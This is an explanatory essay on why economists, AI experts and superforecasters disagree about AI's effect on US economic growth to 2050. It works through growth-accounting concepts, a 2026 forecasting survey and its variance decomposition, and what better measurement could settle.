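# Why forecasters disagree about AI and economic growth to 2050, and what better measurement could settle

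## Growth rates, productivity and compounding

Economic growth is the rise over time in the goods and services an economy produces. In the richest countries, output per person has grown at a roughly constant rate since about 1900, and most official forecasts assume that this will roughly continue. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a reason to doubt that assumption. If computer systems come to do much of the work that people now do, including the research that produces new technology, output could grow faster than it ever has. Economists, forecasters and AI researchers disagree about how much faster. Government agencies and private forecasters typically put long-run American growth at 1.7 percent a year, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey of economists, AI specialists and other groups. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether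 AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, concluded that world growth could plausibly reach 30 percent a year this century.

### Output and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. Gross world product is the same measure for the whole world. GDP growth is the yearly percentage change in GDP after removing inflation.

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, so an economy's output growth is roughly the growth in hours worked plus the growth in labour productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) that output in the private nonfarm business sector grew by 2.6 percent in 2025, with hours worked growing by 0.4 percent and labour productivity by 2.2 percent.

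Labour productivity itself rises for several reasons. A worker with an excavator moves more earth in an hour than a worker with a shovel, although nobody has invented anything new. Statisticians therefore separate the contribution of extra equipment, which they call capital intensity, and that of a more experienced or better educated workforce. What remains is the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. For 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics attributed 0.9 percentage points of labour productivity growth to capital intensity, 0.4 to the composition of the workforce and 0.8 to TFP. (Rounding explains why the parts do not quite add up to 2.2.)

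Total factor productivity (TFP) is a residual, the output growth left over after accounting for growth in labour and capital. It therefore reflects better organisation, economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms, as well as technology. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods for measuring the returns to research, points out that TFP estimates depend on how statisticians value schooling, divide income between labour and capital, and measure real GDP. American TFP growth has averaged 0.9 percent a year since 1987, with 1.3 percent in 2000–07 and 0.6 percent in 2007–19. An AI contribution of half a percentage point a year would be more than half that average, but smaller than the 0.7-point difference between those two periods.

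The distinction also affects where gains from AI appear. Computers, software and research spending count as capital. If a firm buys servers and software and its staff then produce more per hour, labour productivity rises, but part of the rise comes from higher capital intensity and does not count as TFP growth. A forecast of one extra point of labour productivity growth is therefore a weaker claim than a forecast of one extra point of TFP growth.

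### A higher level or a faster rate

Suppose output would otherwise grow by 2.5 percent a year, and AI makes the whole economy 10 percent more productive over ten years, then has no further effect. Growth is about 3.5 percent for the decade and then returns to 2.5 percent, leaving output permanently 10 percent above its old path. Economists call this a level effect. If AI instead raises growth to 3.5 percent permanently, which is a growth-rate effect, the gap between the new path and the old one widens every year. The growth figures for the two economies are practically the same during the first ten years, but by 2050 the first economy is 2.0 times its 2026 size and the second is 2.3 times.

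Many projections of AI's effect are of a one-time rise in the level of GDP. One that Karger and colleagues cite, from the Wharton budget model, is that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. The gain is complete once firms have automated the tasks they can profitably automate. A lasting rise in the growth rate needs a source of gains that keeps renewing itself, which in most growth theory is research.

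### What the disputed rates amount to by 2050

Small differences in a growth rate compound into large differences in output. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked four groups to forecast American GDP growth: economists, AI experts (staff of AI companies and AI policy researchers), "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and members of the public. Respondents gave an all-things-considered forecast and another for a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The table compounds several of the median forecasts, along with some reference rates, over the 24 years from 2026 to 2050.

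| Growth per year | Output in 2050 (2026 = 1) | Years to double | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 1.5 | 41 | Typical long-run baseline |
| 2.5% | 1.8 | 28 | Economists, all things considered |
| 3.0% | 2.0 | 23 | AI experts, all things considered |
| 3.5% | 2.3 | 20 | Economists, rapid scenario |
| 4.0% | 2.6 | 18 | Superforecasters, rapid scenario |
| 5.3% | 3.5 | 13 | AI experts, rapid scenario |
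| 10% | 9.8 | 7 | Illustration |
| 30% | 540 | 2.6 | Davidson's threshold for explosive growth |

The survey's figures for 2050 are average growth rates for the five years up to that date, so the table overstates the output respondents expect by then because it applies those rates to the whole period. If growth rose evenly from 2.4 percent in 2025 to 5.3 percent in 2050, output would multiply by about 2.5, compared with 3.5 at a constant 5.3 percent. The last row implies much faster change than the others. Davidson calculates that electrification, which took Britain and the United States from about 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years at ten times the present pace of change.

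### How easily one input replaces another

Whether AI can produce growth like that in the table's lower rows depends partly on how well machines can substitute for people. Laptops and office workers are complements. The first billion laptops, given to the workers who would gain most, raise output, but after ten billion, another billion adds almost nothing because no one is left to use them. Gas and electric hobs in a restaurant kitchen are substitutes, because a cook with plenty of one has little need for the other.

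The elasticity of substitution, written σ, puts a number on this. It is the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when the relative price of those inputs changes by one percent. Below 1 the inputs are complements and the scarce one limits output; above 1 they are substitutes. The standard formula that builds in a fixed value of σ is the constant-elasticity production function:

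Y = [ a·M^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·L^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is output, M is work done by machines, L is work done by people, and a is the weight on machines. (The formula takes a simpler limiting form at σ = 1.) If the weights are equal and human work is fixed, then with σ = 0.5, a tenfold increase in machine work multiplies output by 1.8, a hundredfold increase multiplies it by 1.98, and no increase can more than double it. With σ = 2, the same tenfold and hundredfold increases multiply output by about 4 and 30, and there is no ceiling. Economists use the terms "bottleneck" and "weak link" for a slow-improving task that other tasks cannot replace.

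The formula applies to research as well as production. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a version of it, with σ below 1, for the tasks that make up AI research.

### Where new technology comes from

Growth theorists link the speed of technical progress to research through an idea production function, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in its now usual form in 1995. Leaving out a constant, it is:

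dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, and R is research effort, for example the number of researchers. For a whole economy, A is usually TFP. Economists have also fitted the equation to single fields such as computer chips, crop yields and chess software, and more recently to AI.

The exponent λ captures duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is below 1, progress speeds up by less because some researchers repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results, an effect usually called "stepping on toes" (Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). With λ at 0.75, doubling the number of researchers speeds progress up by a factor of about 1.7.

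The exponent β captures how quickly further progress gets harder as technology advances, because researchers find the easier ideas first. Its role is clearest after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left side into the growth rate of technology:

(dA/dt)/A = R^λ · A^(−β)

If β is 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate that a given research effort produces, and if β is larger, the rate falls by more.

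The ratio r = λ/β, called the "returns to research", combines the two effects. It is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With no duplication, r is 1/β. When technology grows steadily, it grows at r times the rate of research effort, because steady growth requires R^λ to rise as fast as A^β.

That relation explains why constant growth has so far needed ever more researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate that research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year from 1930 to 2015, doubling about every sixteen years. Growth of output per person in the leading economies did not speed up over that time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that chips, agriculture and drug development have also needed substantially more research labour to keep up the same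 rate of progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adopts λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, which makes r about 0.31, so research effort that grows by 4 percent a year supports technology growth of 1.25 percent a year. Doubling that to 2.5 percent would require research effort to grow by 8 percent a year indefinitely. If the number of researchers stopped growing, progress would continue, but its rate would fall towards zero.

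For most of history, the extra researchers came from technology itself, because better farming fed more people and more people had more ideas. According to Davidson, this loop broke around 1880, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier. Population and research kept growing, but new ideas no longer led directly to more people. AI could restore the loop if better technology led to more AI systems that did research.

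Chan and colleagues analyse the purest case, in which AI does all AI research on a fixed stock of computer chips. If doubling the quality of software (A) doubles the supply of research labour (R), the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). When r is above 1, the growth rate rises as software improves. At exactly 1 it stays constant, and below 1 it falls. (Ord uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point.) The threshold matters only because the research improves the AI that carries it out. In the historical economy, growth could hold steady even with r far below 1 because the supply of human researchers kept rising.

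Here A is the quality of AI software, and faster progress in it does not translate one for one into GDP. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up overall technological progress by much, because physical experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation take time.

### Two meanings of explosive growth

"Explosive growth" has two meanings in this literature. In growth theory, it means growth at a rate that keeps rising. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) equates it with "superexponential" growth. In forecasting, it often means growth that crosses a threshold, usually Davidson's figure of 30 percent a year for gross world product, about ten times the present rate.

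An economy can meet either definition without meeting the other. If growth jumped to 30 percent a year and stayed there, the economy would be past the threshold, but its growth would be ordinary exponential growth. If the growth rate started at 2.5 percent in 2026 and was multiplied by 1.1 every year, growth would meet the theorist's definition of explosive from the start but would reach 30 percent only in about 2052. Neither definition requires output to become infinite. Some models contain a "singularity", a date at which the modelled quantity goes to infinity, but Ord shows that growth can outpace every exponential without such a date. He also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real process to follow a model all the way to a singularity.

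### The quantities on which forecasts turn

Forecasts for 2050 depend first on AI capability, meaning what AI systems can do as cheaply and reliably as a person. They depend separately on diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and households after it becomes available. Karger and colleagues told their respondents that the scenarios described only capabilities, and that regulation, social norms or difficulties of integration could delay use. Capability and diffusion together determine the share of tasks automated in production and research. The elasticity σ then determines how much the tasks still left to people limit overall output, and β determines how long a speed-up in research can last before harder problems offset it.

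## What economists, AI experts and official bodies forecast

The survey by Karger and colleagues is the most detailed record of how informed people expect AI to affect American growth. Its final sample consists of 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from companies and 25 from policy institutes), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour, and the best written explanations won prizes. Respondents forecast average growth over two five-year periods, 2025–29 and 2045–49. For GDP, they gave a low, a central and a high estimate (their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles).

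### The scenarios and the growth forecasts

Respondents gave an all-things-considered forecast and one for each of three scenarios of what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI handles almost all such jobs that would take five days, and driverless taxis go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses every freelance software engineer, does years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can assist in any home or factory. An AI system counted as able to do a task only if it could do so as cheaply and reliably as a person.

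On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent probability, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. The table shows each group's median forecasts of GDP growth for 2045–49.

| Group | Probability of rapid scenario (mean) | All things considered | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Rapid, 10th–90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
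| AI experts | 16% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 18% | 3.0% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

(For the public's all-things-considered median, Karger and colleagues report both 3.0 and 2.8 percent, from slightly different numbers of respondents.)

The percentiles in the last column describe a typical respondent's own uncertainty, not how far respondents differ from each other. AI experts differed widely on growth in the rapid scenario, with a quarter forecasting 10 percent or more and another quarter 3.1 percent or less. The middle half of economists' forecasts ranged from 3.0 to 4.5 percent.

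Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expects growth that the United States has seen before. American GDP grew by an average of 4.06 percent a year from 1951 to 1973. The population was growing faster then, so GDP growth of 3.5 percent in the 2040s could mean faster growth per person than in the post-war boom. Karger and colleagues calculate that American GDP in 2050 would be $54.7 trillion in the rapid scenario and $43.7 trillion on the economists' all-things-considered forecast, assuming that growth changes evenly between the two forecast periods.

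The same respondents forecast TFP growth, from a recent five-year average of about 1 percent.

| Group | 2025–29, all things considered | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, all things considered | 2045–49, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| AI experts | 1.2% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Superforecasters | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Public | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 2.5% |

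The economists expect total factor productivity to grow about half a percentage point faster by the late 2040s than it does now. That is close to the acceleration during the information technology boom of the late 1990s, which Karger and colleagues put at 0.65 percentage points.

Economists and AI experts give the same TFP forecast for the rapid scenario in the late 2040s, but the AI experts' GDP forecast is 1.8 points higher. Labour force participation cannot explain the gap, since AI experts expect it to be slightly lower in that scenario than economists do. AI experts may therefore expect much more investment. Many respondents mentioned AI's need for data centres, power and computing equipment, all of which count as capital. Some of the gap may also come from inconsistent answers, because respondents forecast TFP and GDP separately.

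### Official projections

For 2025–29, the economists' median forecast of 2.5 percent is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected. Those eight range from 1.9 to 2.1 percent, and the ninth, from the White House budget office, is 2.8 percent. Of the nine bodies, only the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, publish projections as far as the late 2040s. One projects 1.3 percent and the other 1.6 percent.

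The economists' all-things-considered forecast is 0.9 to 1.2 points above the official ones, about as much as the rapid scenario adds to their forecast. Expectations about AI cannot explain the whole gap, because the economists' median for the slow scenario, 2.0 percent, is also above both projections. Their other answers explain a few tenths of a point at most. They expect TFP growth of 1.5 percent in the late 2040s, against the CBO's 1.1. But they also expect only 58.3 percent of adults to be in the labour force by 2050, against the CBO's 62.1, which would slow workforce growth by about a quarter of a point a year and offset part of the difference in TFP. Respondents may have assumed more investment or faster population growth. They may also have started from the recent growth rate of 2.4 percent and adjusted it only a little.

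The Financial Times more recently asked 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States about the coming decade, and 54 percent said that AI would bring important economic benefits and significant productivity gains to many or almost all G20 countries, according to the newspaper's article, republished in Búsqueda as *La economía mundial se encamina a un auge impulsado por IA* (October 2026). This result does not include a growth rate, and a significant gain could still be small compared with the growth rates in dispute here. The same article cites World Bank figures for world productivity growth of 1.4 percent a year in the 2000s, 1.1 percent in the 2010s and an expected 0.8 percent in this decade. If AI restored the rate of the 2000s, annual growth would rise by 0.6 percentage points, which many economists would call significant.

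### Why most respondents expect moderate growth

Most respondents thought that AI would improve a great deal by 2030 but that growth would change little. The economists' most common explanation was slow and uneven diffusion. They pointed out that electrification, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that gains would be smaller in sectors where human labour remains the bottleneck. Others cited the years needed to build power plants, data centres and robot factories. Ageing, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change could offset part of any gains from AI. Karger and colleagues report that some economists doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none has done so.

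Superforecasters relied on historical growth trends more than any other group did. AI policy researchers were the most likely to mention an investment bubble, in which AI falls short of expectations and companies can no longer raise money to develop it.

Economists who considered much faster growth usually attributed it to research. One thought AI's effect on productivity would be moderate and similar across the scenarios "except for the impact on innovation and scientific discoveries", where faster progress would change the outlook. The fifth of all respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 also stressed scientific breakthroughs, which they expected to outweigh demographic and political obstacles. Some of them doubted that American GDP would still be a useful measure if this happened.

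The rapid scenario also extended the range of growth forecasts downward. Economists mentioned war, social unrest, loss of control over AI systems and large numbers of people leaving work. One wrote that a catastrophe could reduce growth to zero. These risks help explain why the typical economist's low estimate for growth in the late 2040s is only 1.0 percent in the rapid scenario, even though AI in that scenario can do most human work.

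Bayesian Investor's blog post *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) quotes an economist who says that AI adds most to growth while firms are adopting it. If industries finish adopting it by 2045, growth in 2045–50 could be low even though AI had already made the economy much larger. Because of this level effect, a low forecast for the late 2040s does not by itself imply a small total effect.

### Forecasts of much faster growth

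No group's median comes near the 30 percent a year that Davidson thought plausible this century. Karger and colleagues also contrast their results with the "transformative" effects that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, described in a 2024 essay. Their literature review includes two other high figures. In a 2024 model by the economist Anton Korinek, productivity growth could exceed 18 percent a year if AI outperforms most workers. In a review of the arguments the same year, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of growth far above recent trends by 2100, provided developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour.

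These figures conflict with the survey less directly than they seem to. Korinek's is a model result, Erdil and Besiroglu's is conditional, and both their estimate and Davidson's cover the period to 2100, with Davidson's applying to the whole world. Someone could accept all of them and still expect American growth of 3 percent in the late 2040s if they thought broad automation would probably come later. That reasoning mostly doesn't apply to the rapid scenario, which assumes machines capable of broad automation by 2030. Respondents who forecast 3.5 percent for that scenario disagree with the explosive-growth literature about how such machines would affect the economy. Karger and colleagues find that this kind of disagreement accounts for far more of the spread in forecasts than disagreement about AI progress does.

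Bayesian Investor, a blogger who took part in the survey as a superforecaster, holds a view close to Davidson's and forecasts growth of 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050, with a range from 11 to 85 percent. (The figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, a parallel survey to which the blogger gave equivalent answers in February 2026.) At 32 percent a year, the American economy would become about 260 times larger over the twenty years. It would become eight times larger at 11 percent and 1.6 times larger at the economists' 2.5 percent.

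The number rests on the argument that population growth raises GDP and that human-level AI amounts to very rapid population growth. Once machines can do most work, output is limited by something like how fast factories can build robots, and manufacturing can expand by well over 20 percent a year. The post does not show that energy, materials and regulation would permit such rates across a whole economy for two decades. Its author gave the rapid scenario a 49 percent probability, the highest of any superforecaster, so the post represents the view of a small minority of the group.

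### How far to trust the survey

The blogger Bayesian Investor makes two criticisms of the survey that deserve attention whether or not the 32 percent is right. The scenarios fix AI's abilities in 2030 but do not describe the following twenty years. A respondent could assume that progress stops soon after 2030, or that it continues until machines have replaced nearly all workers, and the two assumptions lead to very different forecasts for 2050. Bayesian Investor expected that replacement during the 2030s in both the moderate and the rapid scenario, and so found the distinction between them of little use for long-run forecasts. The blogger also rejects the survey's separation of capability from diffusion beyond the next few years. Adoption has taken decades because existing firms change slowly, but past adoption may be a poor guide if AI can found and run new companies.

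Another weakness is the low response rate. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (3 percent) completed the survey. They later excluded 26 who did not meet their criteria. Participation was lowest in the AI industry, where 30 people responded from invitation lists of 2,209 names, some of them duplicates. Bayesian Investor suspects that the employees who expected the least from AI were the most willing to give up a day's work. Nobody can check this, and the opposite bias is also possible, since people who find the subject important may be more willing to spend eight hours on it.

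The AI experts' median forecast could depend on who replied. Forty-seven of them forecast GDP growth for the late 2040s, and about twelve put it at 10 percent or more in the rapid scenario. By a rough calculation, about two dozen more replies like those would have raised the median from 5.3 to 10 percent. The economists' median is less sensitive to who replied, because far fewer of them gave high figures. But their sample includes only two of the well-known economists the researchers set out to recruit, and it is younger and more European than the list of people invited. Weighting the answers to correct for experience and location lowered the growth forecasts somewhat.

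LEAP offers a partial check on the main survey because it recruited its members separately and asked them a shorter version of the questions in February and March 2026. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a probability of 20 percent, twice the median in the main survey. The growth forecasts differed less. For long-run growth in the rapid scenario, the median forecast was 4.0 percent among LEAP's 54 economists and 6.0 percent among its 126 AI experts. The main result is therefore unlikely to be due to the survey having recruited unusually cautious AI experts by chance. According to Bayesian Investor, LEAP's long-run question covered the whole period from 2030 to 2050. If so, the median respondent did not expect a great boom in the 2030s followed by modest growth in the late 2040s. But LEAP also depends on volunteers, and comparing the two surveys would not reveal a bias they share.

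Karger and colleagues also raise the possibility that respondents stayed too close to the past. The survey's web page displayed historical data prominently beside the questions, and the economists' forecast of 2.5 percent is near the recent average and far above the official projections, as one would expect if they had relied too heavily on history. Starting from history is reasonable when growth has been stable for over a century, but it is a poor method for a scenario that removes the dependence on human labour behind that stability. The respondents' forecasts for that scenario therefore deserve less weight than their forecasts for slow or moderate progress. The superforecasters' record does not settle the matter, because most of them qualified in a tournament on geopolitical events, not on growth decades ahead.

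### Interest rates as a forecast

Interest rates provide evidence about growth expectations that does not depend on who answers a survey. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so expectations of fast growth should raise interest rates. In the simplest textbook model, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is i = ρ + θ·g, where g is the expected growth of consumption per person, ρ measures impatience, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. If ρ is 1 percent and θ is 1, expected growth of 2 percent implies a real rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 30 percent implies 31 percent. Long-term real yields on American government bonds have stayed in the low single digits since the Treasury began issuing inflation-protected bonds in 1997, which suggests that bond investors do not expect explosive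 growth soon. This inference is uncertain because government borrowing, central bank purchases and the demand for safe assets also move yields. People who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more and push rates down, even if they expect the economy to boom. A growth surge that began in the 2040s would affect only the last years of a thirty-year bond. Investors may also share the economists' assumptions, in which case low yields would not independently confirm the survey results.

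## Whether the dispute is about AI or about its economic effects

Two people who forecast different growth rates for 2050 may disagree about how capable AI will become, or they may expect equally capable AI and disagree about its effect on the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham holds that disagreement about capability explains most of the spread in forecasts. Karger and colleagues tested that claim with their survey and reached the opposite conclusion. Tests of AI systems could settle a dispute about capability, but they would do much less to settle one about economic effects.

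### Cunningham's comparison of projections

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compares fourteen projections published between March 2023 and September 2025. The lowest is by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024 that AI would add 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth. He assumed that AI can affect 20 percent of tasks, that firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those (4.6 percent of all tasks) within ten years, and that it will cut the labour cost of each of these tasks by 27 percent. The highest comes from GATE, a growth model that the research organisation Epoch AI published in 2025. With its standard settings, world output grows by 30 percent a year by 2035, because heavy investment in computing power lets AI automate most tasks within two decades. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh reach 18 percent a year in a model where AI can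 do every task within twenty years.

The low projections assume AI not much more capable than today's, and the high ones assume AI that can do nearly everything. Karger and colleagues quote Cunningham's conclusion that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He gives less weight to disagreement about AI's present economic impact, the speed of adoption, and how easily AI services can replace human ones.

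The comparison is imperfect evidence of what people believe, because a projection follows from assumptions that its author may not hold. Cunningham quotes Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, who does not expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years. Acemoglu's figure also covers only ten years.

The projections also differ widely when they assume similar AI capability. Acemoglu's formula is proportional to the share of tasks that AI takes over. Raising that share from 4.6 to 40 percent would raise his total gain over ten years from 0.71 percent to about 6 percent. If AI also saved the whole labour cost of those tasks, the gain would be about 23 percent, or 2 percent a year. These figures are rough because the formula is accurate only for small changes. Cunningham quotes passages in which GATE's developers put world growth at 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent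 of tasks, and elsewhere say that it may exceed 20 percent when AI has automated only 30 percent. The difference between 2 percent and 12 or more comes from how the models treat investment and research, which are economic questions.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

A wide spread of survey answers may reflect uncertainty within each forecaster's view, disagreement between forecasters, or both. Two economists who both forecast growth of 2.5 percent, and both think it could be anywhere from 1 to 5 percent, are uncertain but agree. If one is sure of 2 percent and the other is sure of 4, the spread comes entirely from disagreement.

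One person can be uncertain about both AI's capabilities and their economic effects. In a discussion published by Epoch AI, a participant says he is only 70 or 80 percent sure that AI as good as humans at everything, and cheap to run, would bring economic growth of 30 percent a year. He also does not know when such AI will arrive. Given both doubts, he expects growth of that kind in about twenty years or slightly more.

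Karger and colleagues separate uncertainty from disagreement, and capability from economic effects, by splitting the variance of the forecasts (the average squared distance from the mean). They fit a normal distribution to each respondent's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for GDP growth, once for the all-things-considered forecast and once for the rapid scenario.

They did not ask for the 10th and 90th percentiles in the slow and moderate scenarios, so they treat those two as one and work out its distribution from the other answers. If a respondent gives the rapid scenario a probability p, then consistency requires:

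m = p·m_R + (1 − p)·m_S

v = p·v_R + (1 − p)·v_S + p·(1 − p)·(m_R − m_S)²

Here m and v are the mean and variance of the all-things-considered forecast, the subscript R refers to the rapid scenario, and the subscript S refers to the slow and moderate scenarios combined. Solving the two equations gives m_S and v_S, the only quantities missing from the respondent's answers.

The researchers then pool the respondents. The pooled distribution is the one that would result from picking a scenario at its average probability, picking a respondent, and drawing a growth rate from that respondent's distribution for that scenario. Respondents who think a scenario likely count for more within it. Let D be the difference between the pooled mean in the rapid scenario and the pooled mean otherwise. The total variance is the sum of four parts:

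- Uncertainty within scenarios is the average variance of respondents' own distributions for a given scenario.
- Disagreement within scenarios is the variance of respondents' means for a given scenario, averaged over the scenarios.
- Uncertainty over scenarios is the average of p·(1 − p), multiplied by D².
- Disagreement over scenarios is the variance of p across respondents, multiplied by D².

If Cunningham is right, disagreement over scenarios should be large. If forecasters mainly dispute the economics, disagreement within scenarios should be larger.

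### An example with two forecasters

Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two invented forecasters. Forecaster A gives the rapid scenario a 40 percent probability and expects growth of 8.0 percent if it happens and 2.0 percent if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10 percent probability and expects growth of 6.0 percent if it happens and 2.4 percent if it doesn't. Both forecasters' growth forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points in the rapid scenario and 0.6 points otherwise.

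The average probability of the rapid scenario is 25 percent. A thinks this scenario is four times as likely as B does, so A's forecast gets four-fifths of the weight within it, and the pooled mean is 0.8 × 8.0 + 0.2 × 6.0 = 7.6 percent. Outside the rapid scenario, A's forecast gets two-fifths of the weight, and the pooled mean is 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 2.24 percent. D is therefore 5.36 points, and D² is 28.7.

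Uncertainty within scenarios is 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47. The two forecasters' means differ by 2 points in the rapid scenario and 0.4 points otherwise, so the weighted disagreement within scenarios is 0.19. The value of p·(1 − p) is 0.24 for A and 0.09 for B, which averages 0.165, so uncertainty over scenarios is 0.165 × 28.7 = 4.74. Each forecaster's probability is 15 percentage points from the average, so disagreement over scenarios is 0.15² × 28.7 = 0.65.

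Disagreement over scenarios makes up 11 percent of the total of 6.05, and disagreement within scenarios makes up 3 percent, so Cunningham's diagnosis would be correct for these two people.

### The survey result

The table gives the same breakdown for the survey's forecasts of GDP growth, as percentages of total variance.

| Forecasts | Uncertainty within scenarios | Disagreement within scenarios | Uncertainty over scenarios | Disagreement over scenarios |
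|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two invented forecasters | 7.8 | 3.1 | 78 | 11 |
| Economists, 2025–29 | 78.7 | 16.1 | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| Economists, 2045–49 | 75.3 | 19.4 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| AI experts, 2045–49 | 65.1 | 31.1 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| Superforecasters, 2045–49 | 78.3 | 18.2 | 3.1 | 0.3 |

Economists' disagreement about growth within a scenario is about sixty times as large as their disagreement over which scenario will occur. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists mainly disagree about what capable AI would do to the economy.

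Respondents' own uncertainty is the largest figure in each of the survey's rows. Economists' pooled forecasts for the late 2040s have a standard deviation of 2.2 points. If all disagreement vanished and each economist stayed as unsure as before, the standard deviation would fall only to about 1.9.

A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. Karger and colleagues split the economists into those who gave the rapid scenario an above-median probability and the rest. The median all-things-considered growth forecast for the late 2040s was 3.0 percent in the first group and 2.5 percent in the second, though the two groups' forecasts overlapped considerably. The first group also forecast higher growth under the rapid scenario itself (4.0 percent against 3.3), so beliefs about how likely rapid progress is and how much it would raise growth are not independent.

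Economists disagree about AI progress despite the figure of 0.3 percent. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. The figure is small because disagreement over scenarios is the spread in those probabilities multiplied by D², and the published shares imply that D is only about 1.4 points for economists in the late 2040s. Even if every economist had been certain, with 14 percent sure of the rapid scenario and the rest sure it would not happen, disagreement over scenarios would have been about 5.3 percent of the variance, still far below 19.4 percent.

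This makes the result robust for these economists but limits how far it extends. Most of them think that even very capable AI would add little to growth, so their forecasts depend little on whether it arrives. Among people who believed that it would add 20 points, the same spread of probabilities would produce roughly three times as much variance as the economists' disagreement within scenarios does now. Cunningham's comparison includes projections of that size, but few people in the survey's sample hold such views.

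### Disagreement about AI that the method counts as economic

The scenarios stop at 2030, so the method counts disagreement about later AI as disagreement about its economic effects, as Bayesian Investor objected. The forecasts for 2025–29 can be used to check the result, because progress after 2030 cannot affect them. In those forecasts, too, disagreement within scenarios is much larger than disagreement between them, at 16.1 percent against 0.3 percent.

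Disagreement within scenarios is larger in the later forecasts. For 2025–29, its standard deviation is about 0.6 points among both economists and AI experts. For 2045–49, it is about 0.9 points among economists and 1.3 among AI experts. Some growth is natural over a longer horizon, since small differences of opinion about investment or research have more time to matter. But AI experts have the most detailed views on where AI goes after 2030, and their disagreement grows the most, as one would expect if part of it were about AI's later capabilities rather than its economic effects.

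Combining the slow and moderate scenarios causes a similar problem. If one economist is nearly certain of moderate progress and another expects slow progress, they disagree about AI, but the method counts this as disagreement within one scenario. Of the 19.4 percent, 12.4 points come from this combined scenario and 7.0 from the rapid one. But the median economist expects growth to be only 0.8 percentage points higher with moderate progress than with slow progress. Even if half the economists had been certain of slow progress and half of moderate progress, this difference would account for only about 3 of the 12.4 points. The 7.0 points from the rapid scenario alone also far exceed 0.3.

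Each scenario also combines software with robotics. Someone who accepts the rapid scenario but expects robots to lag behind may forecast lower growth because of that belief, which is again about AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that such differences would weaken their case against Cunningham. They add that two people could agree on what "rapid" means while one expects AI just past the threshold and the other expects it far beyond. They reply that respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. This makes wildly different readings unlikely, but it does not show how far behind each respondent expected robots to be, which could matter a great deal for growth in an economy with factories, farms and hospitals.

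The result also depends on how the data were handled. Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10 percent to keep a few extreme answers from dominating the variance, so a forecast of 30 percent counts as 10. The cap has a limited effect on the economists' forecasts, because even in the rapid scenario more than nine-tenths of their pooled distribution for the late 2040s lies below it. For AI experts, it removes much of the upper range. The cap reduces both D and the disagreement within scenarios, so it is hard to say which diagnosis it favours. Because of the cap, the breakdown is little help in understanding the dispute over explosive growth.

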